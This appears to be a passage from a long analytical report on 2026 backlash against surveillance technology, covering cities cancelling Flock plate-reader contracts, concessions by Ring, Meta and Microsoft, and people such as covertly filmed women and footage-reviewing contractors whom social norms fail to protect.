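The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a second database, which lists local governments that have cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts and the reason for each decision. It has 30 entries for the first 22 days of October 2026. In 21 of those places, officials ended the contract early instead of letting it run out.

Many of those who cancelled camera contracts said public disapproval was the reason. The police department in Tewksbury, Massachusetts, concluded that the technology lacked "the community support needed to continue its use". The chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said his department couldn't convince the public to trust Flock. These statements are much better evidence that social pressure limited a technology than anything available for Google Glass, because they come from the people who made the decisions.

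Tempe, Arizona, switched off its plate readers on 26 August and gave up an $80,000 contract, even though its own monthly audits had found no misuse. The city had already stopped sharing data automatically with other agencies and had opened a public website about its searches. The mayor, Corey Woods, agreed that the cameras had helped officers but thought "the risk of misuse is too great". Cave Creek, a more Republican town nearby, dropped Flock three hours after Tempe's shutdown.

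Other decisions had less to do with disapproval. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". Officials in Maries County, Missouri, cancelled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. Some Texas communities lost state money for the cameras when Governor Greg Abbott cut it off in late August, and at least two Florida cities cancelled after the state barred plate readers from its highways. State leaders were partly responding to the same public anger, but residents of those communities may not have shared it.

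Ending a contract also doesn't immediately end the recording. Tempe's cameras stopped collecting data but stayed on their poles until Flock could remove them. Elsewhere, officials put bags over the lenses. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have unplugged or taken down cameras themselves because Flock ignored their requests. South Windsor, Connecticut, voted to remove the cameras and purge the data.

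El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without its approval. In July, the Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners had voted to require public comment and a board vote on any new plate-reader contract. Both rules resemble the surveillance-oversight ordinances described above, and San Diego's experience suggests that they are more likely to delay new cameras than to prevent them.

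The backlash may have spread like Granovetter's imagined riot, in which each person joins once enough others have. Officials in Starke County, Indiana, and Foster, Rhode Island, cited concerns raised across their states. A sheriff who would have looked soft on crime by cancelling first runs much less risk once nine others have cancelled. But many councils could also have reacted separately to the same news, because the misuse investigation, the two governors' orders and Flock's conference in Atlanta all came in August.

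The councils may be more united than their voters. In an *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* poll published in the autumn, 51% of Georgia voters opposed police use of surveillance cameras and 43% supported it, yet many of the council votes were unanimous. Opponents of the cameras came to meetings in large numbers, while people who liked them or didn't care mostly stayed at home. Critics of the backlash could fairly say that a committed minority has made the decision in some towns, though its supporters could answer that hardly anyone asked residents before the cameras went up.

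### How many communities have left?

Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Ninety of them did so in August, about four times as many as in July. Other groups' totals differ, partly because they measure different things. DeFlock counted roughly 100 at around the same time, and the Institute for Justice had counted 284 by 22 October. Flock claims thousands of customers.

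| Who is counting | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Justice, late August 2026 | 214 since 2021 | Cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions that ended, suspended or didn't renew a Flock agreement |
| DeFlock, August 2026 | About 100 | Cities that cancelled, switched off their cameras or rejected a deal |
| Institute for Justice, 22 October 2026 | 284 since January 2025 | Local governments that cancelled or didn't renew with any supplier, but not those that paused or switched |
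| Flock, August 2026 | More than 5,000 | "Communities" that use its products |
| Flock, December 2026 | More than 6,000 | The same |

Dividing Secure Justice's 214 by Flock's 5,000 gives about 4%, which is a reasonable indication of scale but not the share of customers who left. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, which may be temporary, and goes back to 2021, when Flock had fewer customers. Flock's figure counts current customers, so anyone who left should no longer be in it. Some reports treat the 5,000 as police agencies or cities, although Flock also sells to shops and homeowners' associations. If a city's police cancel but a gated neighbourhood there keeps its cameras, the same place could be counted in both figures.

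The lists also give equal weight to very different decisions. El Paso's cancellation, which covered 150 cameras, counts as one, and so does Milwaukee County's vote to remove cameras from its parks. The Institute for Justice includes places that cancelled before any camera was working, and seems to have entered the city of Newburgh, New York, twice. The Los Angeles police announced in July that they wouldn't renew their contract with Flock, but were still negotiating with the company in September.

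Flock says it is growing. In August, a spokesperson said new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, and Langley told NPR that Flock would add seven times as many customers during the year as it lost. Flock didn't say how many new partnerships it had signed. Secure Justice counted 165 departures in 2026 up to late August, so these ratios would imply about 1,650 and 1,155 new customers. But "non-renewals" may not include contracts that officials ended early. If only three in ten departures were non-renewals, as in the Institute for Justice's October entries, the ten-to-one ratio would mean about 500 new partnerships.

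The revolt seems to have continued in autumn at a somewhat slower pace. The Institute for Justice lists at least 59 entries for September, about two a day, and its October entries average 1.4 a day. Secure Justice counted nearly three a day in August, though it includes more kinds of decision. Entries for recent weeks may also be added late.

Flock announced on 2 December that it would cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs, according to Primack (2026), *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*. That leaves 1,018 employees, 36% fewer than the roughly 1,600 it had before voluntary departures in October. The company blamed slower growth than it had expected. Investors had valued it at $8.4 billion in April, a price that makes sense only if many more towns sign up, so a council that decides against its first contract can hurt Flock as much as one that cancels. No tracker counts all the councils that quietly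 decided not to buy.

Departures may also make the network less valuable to those who remain. Suppose ten neighbouring towns each pay for 20 cameras and share them, so that every department can search 200. If four towns leave, the other six can search only 120 for the same price. Richmond, Virginia, gave this as its reason for not renewing. Its mayor called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Nearby Henrico County also cancelled in October. Losing a neighbouring county would matter much more to a detective than a 4% loss spread evenly across the country.

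### What Flock conceded

Flock has changed its rules several times. In 2025 it ended the federal pilot programmes and stopped federal agencies from searching its state and national networks. It also added filters that block searches containing immigration or abortion terms where state law forbids such searches, and later made officers choose a type of offence from a menu. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, objected that an officer running an immigration search could choose a more acceptable offence.

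In August 2026 Flock cut the default time it keeps data from 30 days to seven and began requiring a case code for searches. Its new terms of use also forbid customers to stalk or harass anyone, which was already illegal.

The most substantial of these changes is the cut in the retention period from 30 days to seven. If the network reads 20 billion plates a month, the default archive shrinks from about 20 billion records to fewer than five billion. Police can no longer look up where a car went three weeks ago unless someone saved the record as evidence, whether they are investigating a crime or want to know who attended a protest or visited a clinic. But a jealous officer can still look up where his former partner has been this week, and alerts about wanted cars work as before. The seven-day period is also only a default, as the 30-day period was.

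Some cities had already tried similar limits. Flagstaff, Arizona, cut its data retention period to 14 days, left the national and state networks and shared data with only two local agencies. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped this would be enough, but the council ended its contract with Flock after residents filled a public meeting with complaints. By then the dispute was about whether people believed the company, and residents have no easy way to check whether a company has shortened its retention period.

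That may be why Flock's latest promises are mostly about preventing abuse. In December, the company said it would soon launch a product to protect its license plate readers from misuse but didn't explain how it would work. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* lists drones first among the businesses the company will now focus on, followed by "responsible LPR" (license plate readers). Drones are its fastest-growing product line, so a town that removes its roadside cameras could end up with camera drones from the same company.

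### How much do the cameras help police?

Police departments that gave up Flock often did so with regret. Flagstaff's deputy chief called it "such a valuable piece of technology" during the debate over the city's contract. Flock cameras helped police find the body of the man suspected of killing two students at Brown University in December 2025. After Tempe's decision, a Flock spokesperson warned that cases would take longer to solve and that a missing child might not come home.

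Flock says it helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people over the past year. FBI statistics for 2024 imply that American police solved about 1.5 million violent and property crimes, so unless Flock had a part in two-thirds of them, its million must include many lesser offences. The figure also doesn't show how many cases police would have solved without the cameras. An officer who finds a stolen car through Flock might have found it anyway when someone reported it as abandoned.

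There is less independent evidence. In an experiment published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrol cars with plate readers to crime hot spots in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions and found no clear effect on crime. But the experiment used a few cameras on cars rather than a permanent roadside network, and it was more a test of whether the cameras deterred crime than of whether they helped solve it.

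The cancellations of 2026 offer a better test. Researchers could compare the share of car thefts and robberies that police solved before and after the cameras were turned off, in towns that cancelled and similar towns that didn't. If Flock is right, that share should fall in towns like Tempe. The comparison would work best where towns cancelled because of a governor's order rather than local opinion, since a town that cancels on its own may already have had less crime.

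### Do towns replace the cameras?

Denver dropped Flock in 2026 after residents objected to data sharing with immigration enforcement, then signed a one-year contract for plate readers from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and police body cameras. Longmont, Colorado, also signed with a Flock competitor. DeFlock The USA's *Quincy Drops Flock Cameras, But ALPR Surveillance Isn’t Going Away* (2026) describes another such switch. Critics of Flock dislike these substitutions. In NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, Matthew Guariglia of the EFF says such cities are "just replacing one color of camera for another". Schneier (2026), in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, doubts that the change makes a difference.

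Switching to a supplier that shares less might help a Denver resident who objected to officers in other states searching the city's cameras, but it does nothing for someone who objected to the city recording every car. Axon, the new supplier, says its privacy controls are winning it business. Langley found Denver's choice odd because Axon has contracts worth millions of dollars with the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies that residents were worried about.

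Axon's cameras may also be harder to notice. Guariglia thinks Flock drew so much anger partly because people learned to recognise its cameras and then saw them everywhere. According to 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers*, Axon advertises cameras that attach to an existing streetlamp and blend in. Axon also puts plate readers in patrol cars. Like camera glasses in ordinary frames, such cameras may attract fewer complaints.

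Most of the towns that cancelled don't seem to have switched to another provider straight away. The Institute for Justice's list of 284 governments leaves out any that changed provider, so those on it gave up one system without immediately buying another. Tempe said it would not look for a replacement. Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal for Axon cameras when it cancelled Flock, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola cameras three days before its Flock contract expired. 404 Media found only "a handful" of direct switches, though Axon's chief executive told investors that a significant number of agencies wanted to switch. Axon declined to say how much business it had gained.

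After a city cancels its camera contract, cameras it doesn't control can still record its residents. The city of Newburgh voted to end its contract with Flock, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh kept using the company's cameras. Shops and homeowners' associations can also keep theirs, whatever the council decides. A city resident who drives into the town to buy groceries may therefore still appear in the database, and the city's voters have no say over the town council that put the camera there.

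## When does public anger change a company's product?

Between 2024 and 2026, public anger mostly changed products that customers hadn't started using. Ring cancelled an integration with Flock that had never gone live, Meta deleted facial recognition code that nobody could switch on, and Microsoft postponed a feature five days before its launch. Features that people already used usually survived, sometimes with a new safeguard.

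A company's reasons for changing a product are harder to establish than the towns' reasons for dropping Flock. Tewksbury's police said publicly that they lacked community support, but companies seldom admit that critics changed their minds.

### Ring's week in February

During the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, Ring showed a 30-second advertisement for Search Party. When an owner uploads a photo of a lost dog, the feature uses AI to search footage from participating neighbours' cameras for a match. Ring said it was finding more than a dog a day. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) reports that viewers called the advertisement sinister, wondered whether the system would also track people, and said they would turn it off.

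Two days later, the EFF warned that Ring might eventually combine neighbourhood searches with Familiar Faces, its facial recognition feature. The same week, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Amazon to discontinue Familiar Faces. Some customers returned their Ring devices and got refunds, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*. They argued that Ring had changed its terms of service by partnering with Flock, and some feared that their footage would reach immigration agents.

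On 12 February, Ring cancelled its partnership with Flock, announced in October 2025, which would have let police send video requests to Ring owners through Flock's software. Ring (2026) said the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and that the companies had decided jointly. Ring didn't mention the advertisement. The integration had never launched, so Flock had received no customer videos through it.

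Ring cancelled a different product from the one that had angered people. The anger was about Search Party, which didn't involve Flock, and Flock told Fortune it hadn't known the advertisement was coming.

The timing still suggests that the anger mattered. Four days is a short time for the "comprehensive review" Ring described, so the review either began before the Super Bowl or was less thorough than that. The refunds are the best evidence of a link, because those customers objected to Flock by name, but nobody has published the number of refunds. Flock was also losing city contracts by then, which gave Ring a reason to leave regardless of how viewers reacted to the ad. The stated reason could also be true, since a project that seemed worth the engineering time in October might not have once Flock had become a liability. Dated internal documents could settle the question, but neither company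 has released any.

### What Ring kept

Ring kept Search Party, though owners can switch it off for each camera. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told Gioino that people had "made their own narrative of how it works". He said that neighbours who choose not to share their footage keep their privacy, and doubted that much of the population shared the anger on social media. But his argument is about the privacy of camera owners, and someone walking past has no setting to change. Senator Markey's office (2026) says Amazon had acknowledged, in response to an earlier letter, that Ring's privacy protections cover only device owners.

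Ring also kept Community Requests, the tool police use to ask owners for video. Owners can ignore a request, and Ring posts every request publicly. As an example of the tool's value, Ring cites the December 2025 shooting near Brown University, when seven neighbours shared 168 videos, one of which led police to a new witness. In a version of the cancellation statement quoted by Police1, Ring added that it would "continue with our current partners". One of those partners was Axon, which also gained plate-reader contracts from cities that left Flock.

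An earlier victory over Ring's police tools didn't last either. Ring ended its Request for Assistance tool in January 2024, and the EFF called the decision "a victory in a long fight". Twenty months later, Ring launched a similar tool, Community Requests.

Familiar Faces has been even harder to remove. With this feature, a doorbell alert can identify a visitor as "Dad" instead of just "someone". Markey had been writing to Amazon about Ring since 2019, and in October 2025, before the feature launched, he asked the company to abandon it. In June 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reported a proposed class action over the feature. According to *На Amazon подали в суд за распознавание лиц в дверных звонках Ring* (Ferra.ru, 2026), the plaintiff, a Virginia resident, says that millions of Americans have walked past Ring cameras without knowing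 that the devices collected their face data. Amazon had earlier said that it encrypts face data, does not share it, and deletes unidentified faces after 30 days.

By mid-October there were three such suits, one against Amazon and two against Google over its Nest cameras. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) notes that both companies have switched the features off in Illinois, which has the strictest law on biometric consent. Ring had also left Familiar Faces out of Texas and Portland, Oregon. On 13 October Apple, which advertises its privacy, announced a doorbell and cameras for its home system that can recognise familiar faces, despite a year of complaints about Ring's version.

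The Super Bowl reaction also did not stop Ring from adding products. In September it launched a free service for sharing local safety alerts. The service works even for people without a Ring device, according to Wilmot (2026) in *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*. Sampson (2026), in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, describes the service's arrival in the UK and asks whether it could turn neighbourhood watch groups into extensions of police surveillance. In November Ring introduced two home cameras, one on wheels and one that flies, to patrol while the owner is out, according to Henderson (2026) in *Ring quietly launches robots to secure your smart home*.

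### NameTag

NameTag was Meta's internal name for software that would tell people wearing its glasses who they were looking at. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported, from internal documents, that Meta might release it that year. One memo proposed doing so in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy with other things. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes a possible version that would identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. In April, 75 civil liberties groups urged Meta to drop the plan. Meta said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing anything like it.

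On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that core parts of NameTag had been in the glasses' companion app since January. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, but Meta had not switched on any part of NameTag for customers. The app contained three AI models, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The first detected a face, the second cropped the picture, and the third turned the crop into a faceprint, a set of numbers that software can compare with faceprints stored on the phone. The app would show a "Person recognized" alert if it found a match and otherwise keep the cropped face for later processing.

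Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, replied that "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". The next day, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all the feature's code removed. Meta didn't tell WIRED why, or whether it had planned the change before the story came out. Stone later described NameTag as "purely exploratory".

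There is strong evidence that publicity caused the removal, because the code had been in the app for about five months and disappeared within a day or so of the story. The appeal from 75 groups two months earlier had not led Meta to remove it. The story may have had more effect because other people could check WIRED's findings. The EFF examined the app itself and confirmed them, which made it difficult for Meta to keep describing the feature as something it was still considering. Legal risk is another possible cause. Texas, which had already won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over facial data, opened an investigation into the glasses in May.

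Meta lost little by deleting the code, since no customer had used the feature and an app update could restore it. Meta's licence for facial recognition software from Rank One Computing reportedly remained active, according to Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*.

By July, Meta was publicly discussing facial recognition again. In an interview covered in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026), Bosworth said blind people most often ask Meta for a way to know who is in the room. He said they want to recognise "people I know", not search a global database of faces, and that veterans with brain injuries had asked for similar help. Such a feature would be far less dangerous than one that named every stranger with an Instagram account, but it would still have to scan strangers' faces to determine that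 the user didn't know them. The code that WIRED found would also have stored the faces it failed to match.

*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reported in August on a newly published Meta patent for software that identifies people in order to make a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. The patent is weak evidence of Meta's current plans, because patent offices usually publish applications long after companies file them. Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, said on 1 September that facial recognition was "not something we're looking to do right now", so NameTag is better described as postponed than abandoned.

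### The recording light and Instagram's crackdown

The backlash did change glasses that people had already bought. On 7 July, a month after the NameTag story, Meta (2026) announced the tamper detection described earlier. Its second-generation glasses already disabled the camera if something covered the recording light. The company also said it would remove advertisements for tampering services and take legal action against anyone selling those services.

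However, the glasses still kept recording if the wearer covered the light after starting. The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* reports that Meta fixed this on 27 August. Meta also began an advertising campaign to teach the public what the light means, which would be useful if, as the webcam experiment suggested, many people see a recording light without understanding it.

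*Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs by 1 September. Himel estimated that people had tampered with less than a tenth of one percent of the glasses sold. For the 7 million pairs sold in 2025, that would be fewer than 7,000. The small number may mean that most owners behave, or that the fix inconvenienced very few paying customers. It doesn't measure covert filming, because an owner can leave the light on and still film a stranger who doesn't notice it.

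Meta refused a stronger change, saying that a shutter sound loud enough for bystanders to hear at a distance was "simply not practical", although Japanese and South Korean phones have made a shutter sound for two decades. France's data protection regulator had said in June that notification devices "appear insufficient" because of their limited range.

Public anger probably contributed to the new safeguards, but Meta had other reasons for them. In its post, Meta acknowledges "common questions" about the glasses and says that wearable technology needs the trust of the people around the wearer. In February, a California senator had introduced a bill against disabling recording lights (PPC Land, 2026). Meta also had an interest in stopping a few thousand people from damaging the reputation of millions of customers.

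Instagram cracked down on covert videos later that month. Its head, Adam Mosseri, promised to take down videos that exploit or harass people, and Sataua reports that Meta also removed some creators' accounts.

Meta is unusual in controlling both the camera and one of the main places where people publish the footage. A man who makes these videos for an audience loses much of his reward if Instagram removes his account. But he can still post them elsewhere, and the removal doesn't delete his original files or undo the encounters he filmed. It also doesn't affect someone who films for himself. Meta hasn't said how many videos it removed, so it is hard to tell whether the policy reduced the filming or mainly moved the videos to other sites.

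### Super-sensing continues

Meta was planning continuous sensing before the 2026 backlash. According to a 2025 report summarised by UploadVR, the company wanted its AI to run in the background for hours, compared with about 30 minutes on the glasses then available, and Mark Zuckerberg had raised questions about the recording light. Later that year, Meta (2025) said it was working to turn its AI from something the wearer prompts into "an always-available assistant".

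The *Financial Times* report on the super-sensing prototype came out the same week as the tamper-resistant light. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a cynic might see the new safeguard as a distraction from the prototype. A Meta spokesperson said the company was "committed to getting our glasses right" and pointed to its Aria research glasses, which she said help people without capturing photos and videos the way ordinary cameras do.

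Meta promises that the light will blink when the glasses capture something "for your gallery". Biometric Update notes that this wording doesn't cover images that the AI analyses without saving, so Meta could keep the promise while working on continuous sensing. So far, the backlash has strengthened the rule for photographs and videos, but there is no sign that it has stopped work on continuous sensing.

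### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft made a larger change to Recall, a Windows feature that takes snapshots of the user's screen every few seconds so the user can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June with a new line of AI-capable laptops. The snapshots would stay on the computer, but Recall would be on unless the user turned it off.

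Recall would also have captured other people's information. A disappearing message sent to a Recall user might remain in a snapshot after it vanished from the chat. Security researchers who tested early versions found that malicious software on the same computer could read the database of text from the snapshots. The British data protection regulator asked Microsoft about its safeguards.

On 7 June 2024 Microsoft said it had "heard a clear signal" and would leave Recall off unless users turned it on. It also promised to add more encryption and to make users prove who they were, for example with a fingerprint, before opening the archive. On 13 June it withdrew Recall from the launch and sent it back for testing. The finished version came out on 25 April 2025, ten months late. Users had to opt in, and they could uninstall it.

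Recall is the clearest case of cause and effect because Microsoft admitted that it had responded to criticism. The critics also pointed to a specific flaw, which Microsoft would have had reason to fix even without public anger. Changing the default matters because many people never touch their settings, but it protects computer owners better than the people they chat with, who still have no say. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default to keep its users' messages out of Recall.

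The website Windows Central reported in January 2026 that Microsoft was reconsidering Recall and that people inside the company thought the current version had failed. If so, making Recall opt-in may have hurt the product more than delaying it did, though people may also have ignored Recall because they had no use for it.

### The Friend pendant

Friend is a $129 pendant that listens to its wearer's surroundings and acts as a companion by sending comments to their phone. In September 2025 the company put up posters across the New York subway. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, said the campaign cost more than $1 million. People wrote on the posters that AI wasn't their friend, accused the company of surveillance and told readers to talk to their neighbours.

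Schiffmann said he had expected the graffiti and had left white space on the posters for it. Friend kept selling the pendant, and the microphone still listened. The company had sold roughly 3,000 pendants by that autumn, which at $129 each would have brought in about $390,000, well under half the cost of the posters. Those sales are too low to suggest that New Yorkers defeated a popular product, and they don't show whether the graffiti deterred buyers or made more people curious. Many of the messages were also about loneliness and artificial friendship, so a microphone that listened less wouldn't have satisfied the people who wrote them.

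### What did each company give up?

| Case | What the company gave up | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and Flock, February 2026 | A planned link that no customer had used | Search Party, police requests through other partners, and Familiar Faces |
| NameTag, June 2026 | Dormant code | Interest in recognising people the wearer knows |
| Recording light, July and August 2026 | Filming with a covered or broken light, where the glasses detect it | The camera, and the option of sensing without the light |
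| Instagram, July 2026 | Harassing videos and some creators' accounts | The filming, and other places to post |
| Recall, 2024–25 | Ten months and a default setting | Screen capture for users who opt in |
| Friend, 2025 | Nothing publicly known | The pendant |

Microsoft probably made the most expensive of these concessions, because it had to sell its new laptops without Recall after presenting the feature as a main attraction. Ring and Meta gave up things that earned no revenue. Meta's work on the light took engineering time, but it also helped the company argue that its glasses were safe to sell.

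Public anger seems more likely to change a product before launch, since the company can delay a feature without taking anything away from customers or refunding them. The cases don't prove this, because companies also drop unfinished features for engineering reasons, and the public hears about only some of the features they drop.

Advertising gave people something to react to together. Many viewers of Ring's advertisement could see within minutes that others disliked it too, whereas passengers in a railway carriage may stay silent because they don't know whether others share their objection. But the shared reaction didn't determine what each company did next. Ring sells to homeowners who want to feel safe and risks losing sales if it frightens them, while Friend was a little-known company that could benefit from notoriety.

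Organised customers may have influenced Ring, though the number of refunds is unknown. Political pressure on its own looks weaker. Markey wrote to Amazon about Ring for more than six years, and Amazon launched Familiar Faces despite his direct request. The feature is unavailable where a company could face penalties for it. Amazon has switched it off in Illinois, but a Ring doorbell in Virginia may scan the face of a courier making a delivery, even though people in both states saw the same Super Bowl advertisement.

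## Whom do social norms fail to protect?

Informal pressure protects people only if somebody notices the device, dares to object and gets its owner to listen. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, suggested in June 2026 that public opinion would settle how much privacy people can expect around smart glasses (Pero, 2026, *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*). Public opinion does little for people who never see the camera or can't risk objecting to it. It can also turn against people who need a camera to read a menu.

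### Women filmed for an audience

Kassy Zanjani, a social worker, turned down a man in sunglasses at a fast-food restaurant in Vancouver and thought no more about it. A week later, a friend forwarded her an Instagram video of the whole conversation, which the man had filmed with smart glasses. Coffey's *Hit on, then shamed* tells her story and several like it. Most of the women learned about the camera from friends or acquaintances, in some cases after about a million people had watched the video.

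| Person | How they found out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kassy Zanjani, Vancouver | A friend sent her the video a week later | Instagram removed it; TikTok never replied |
| Oonagh, Brighton | Somebody forwarded it a few weeks later | Sussex Police said they could do nothing |
| Elyse, United States | Somebody recognised her and sent it | The man deleted it after a public outcry |
| A woman in London | Not reported | The man offered removal as a "paid service"; TikTok banned his account |
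| Shubnam, Delhi | A text message as the video spread | Instagram found no violation, then removed it three weeks later |

Platforms often removed videos late, or the videos reappeared after removal. In *New fear*, Stahie (2026) reports that the London video had about 40,000 views before platforms began taking it down. Gizmodo's *Extortion Using Smart Glasses Is a Thing Now* reports that it then reappeared on another site. The man denies extortion, and the police opened an investigation.

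Journalists found these cases because the women knew about the videos and were willing to talk, so the table leaves out anyone who wasn't tipped off by a friend. Clare McGlynn, a law professor, says one press report on the glasses led many more women to come forward.

The police in Brighton had little legal basis to act. *Is it illegal to make online videos of someone without their consent* (Basu, 2026) explains that filming a person in public, even covertly, is not automatically unlawful in the UK. The law treats private places differently. In January 2026, a man pleaded guilty to voyeurism in Warrington after using smart glasses to film himself having sex with a woman without her explicit consent. His fine, surcharge and costs came to £1,205.

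In the largest study of these videos, Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney collected 350 Instagram videos of men approaching women, posted between September 2023 and March 2026. Among the videos that men had filmed covertly from their own point of view, the researchers classed about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, according to the university's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). Some news reports wrongly applied that figure to all 350. In about 150 of the videos (around 43%), the women also faced abusive comments, some of which revealed personal details.

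404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* reports that researchers found worse harassment when the filming was more covert. Hiding the camera may encourage worse behaviour, but men who plan to behave badly also have more reason to hide it. The researchers found the videos by searching for hashtags that pickup artists use, and included some that may have been staged. Their figures therefore describe a genre of video and can't show how many wearers film women this way.

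Almost a month after Instagram promised in July to take such videos down, a 404 Media reporter easily found pages of them, including some in which women repeatedly told the man to stop filming.

### What it costs to object

Noticing the camera doesn't always help. Coffey describes a New York woman who realised during a Brazilian wax that her beautician was wearing Ray-Ban Metas. The beautician told her the battery was flat. The client had no way to check this and was in a poor position to argue or leave. She said she felt sick about it for weeks.

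In March 2026, a content creator used Ray-Ban Metas to film a trans rights protest in Delhi, where the organisers had posted volunteers to discourage filming because many participants weren't open about their identity. Shubnam, a transfeminine graphic designer, rebuked him, and in late May he posted footage of the rebuke. *An Indian Trans Person’s Harrowing Encounter Fuels Backlash Against Meta AI* (Rebelo, 2026) reports that it got millions of views and set off a wave of transphobic abuse. Shubnam's own video explaining what had happened reached far fewer people, and strangers now recognise Shubnam from the memes.

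In the worked example earlier, each objection left the wearer 5 units worse off. This creator instead gained an audience from the objection, so bystanders who were more willing to object might have given him more material. Pressure on Instagram got the video removed, but only after he had gained the publicity.

The people who respond to disapproval are mostly those who weren't causing trouble. Engadget interviewed five creators and photographers about the backlash, and none had received an unwanted comment in person. Yet one wouldn't wear his smart glasses outside his home, and another folded them and hung them on his shirt in crowds to show he wasn't using them. A man who makes harassment videos cares about his viewers' approval and, like the rancher Frank Ellis, doesn't care what his neighbours think.

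### Footage that contractors reviewed

Neither wearers nor bystanders can see what happens to footage after it leaves the glasses. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had been labelling footage from Meta's glasses to help train Meta's AI. Fortune (2026) quotes one of them: "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." The workers also described footage of people using the bathroom and having sex.

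Julia Lindblom, one of the Swedish journalists, told Rebelo that asking the AI a question can make the glasses capture and send images or sound. A wearer who asks what is on a shelf may not think of that as filming, and a person standing beside the shelf wouldn't either.

The first lawsuit followed in March. Engadget's *Meta hit with a class action lawsuit over smart glasses' privacy claims* describes it as a false advertising case in federal court in San Francisco. According to *‘Seeing Everything’*, a summary on ClassAction.org, the proposed class was people and entities that had bought the glasses in the United States. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had sold the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without telling buyers that staff and contractors might watch their recordings.

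That argument doesn't apply to bystanders, who saw no such promise and bought nothing. On 31 August, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed an amended complaint that added people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Its central claim, quoted in Hong's *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026), is that even bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be recorded "cannot have consented" to the collection and human review of their data. Better recording lights wouldn't solve this problem, because a light shows only that the camera is on. By October, more than 70 people were suing, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026).

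Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. It told Hong that, like many other companies, it may review Meta AI users' data to improve its products, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. According to the complaint, some workers still saw recognisable faces. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The Sama workers were the only people in a position to notice the problem, and they objected. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the workers' accounts appeared. Other contractors' staff could reasonably take this as a warning, though the timing doesn't prove that Meta was punishing the workers. If those staff keep quiet, the next bystanders may never learn that anyone reviewed footage of them.

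### People at work

Workers often can't walk away from a camera. 404 Media describes people with wearable cameras who film and antagonise shop staff, and others who film massage workers for online attention. A customer being filmed could leave, but a cashier who leaves may lose her job, and her manager may care more about keeping the wearer as a customer than about her privacy.

The problem is worse when the employer owns the camera. In 2021, *Vice* reported that drivers who delivered Amazon parcels had to consent to AI cameras in their vans or lose their jobs. The cameras recorded throughout the route and flagged behaviour such as yawning. Drivers could see the cameras and might all have hated them, but their disapproval did not affect whether the cameras were installed. In 2025, Amazon announced camera glasses for delivery drivers, which scan parcels and show directions. A driver wearing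 them would also be a worker under observation, and a householder who objected would be complaining to someone with little say over their use.

Some employers ban camera glasses, but usually to protect themselves. The US Air Force bans personnel in uniform from wearing smart glasses that can take photos or video or use AI. The Independent's *Air Force bans airmen from using smart glasses* gives the reason as "operational security". Australia's government announced rules in September 2026 for wearable recorders in its workplaces, citing both privacy and security. Such rules also protect employees from being recorded by colleagues, but they don't necessarily stop an employer from installing its own cameras.

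### Immigration agents in camera glasses

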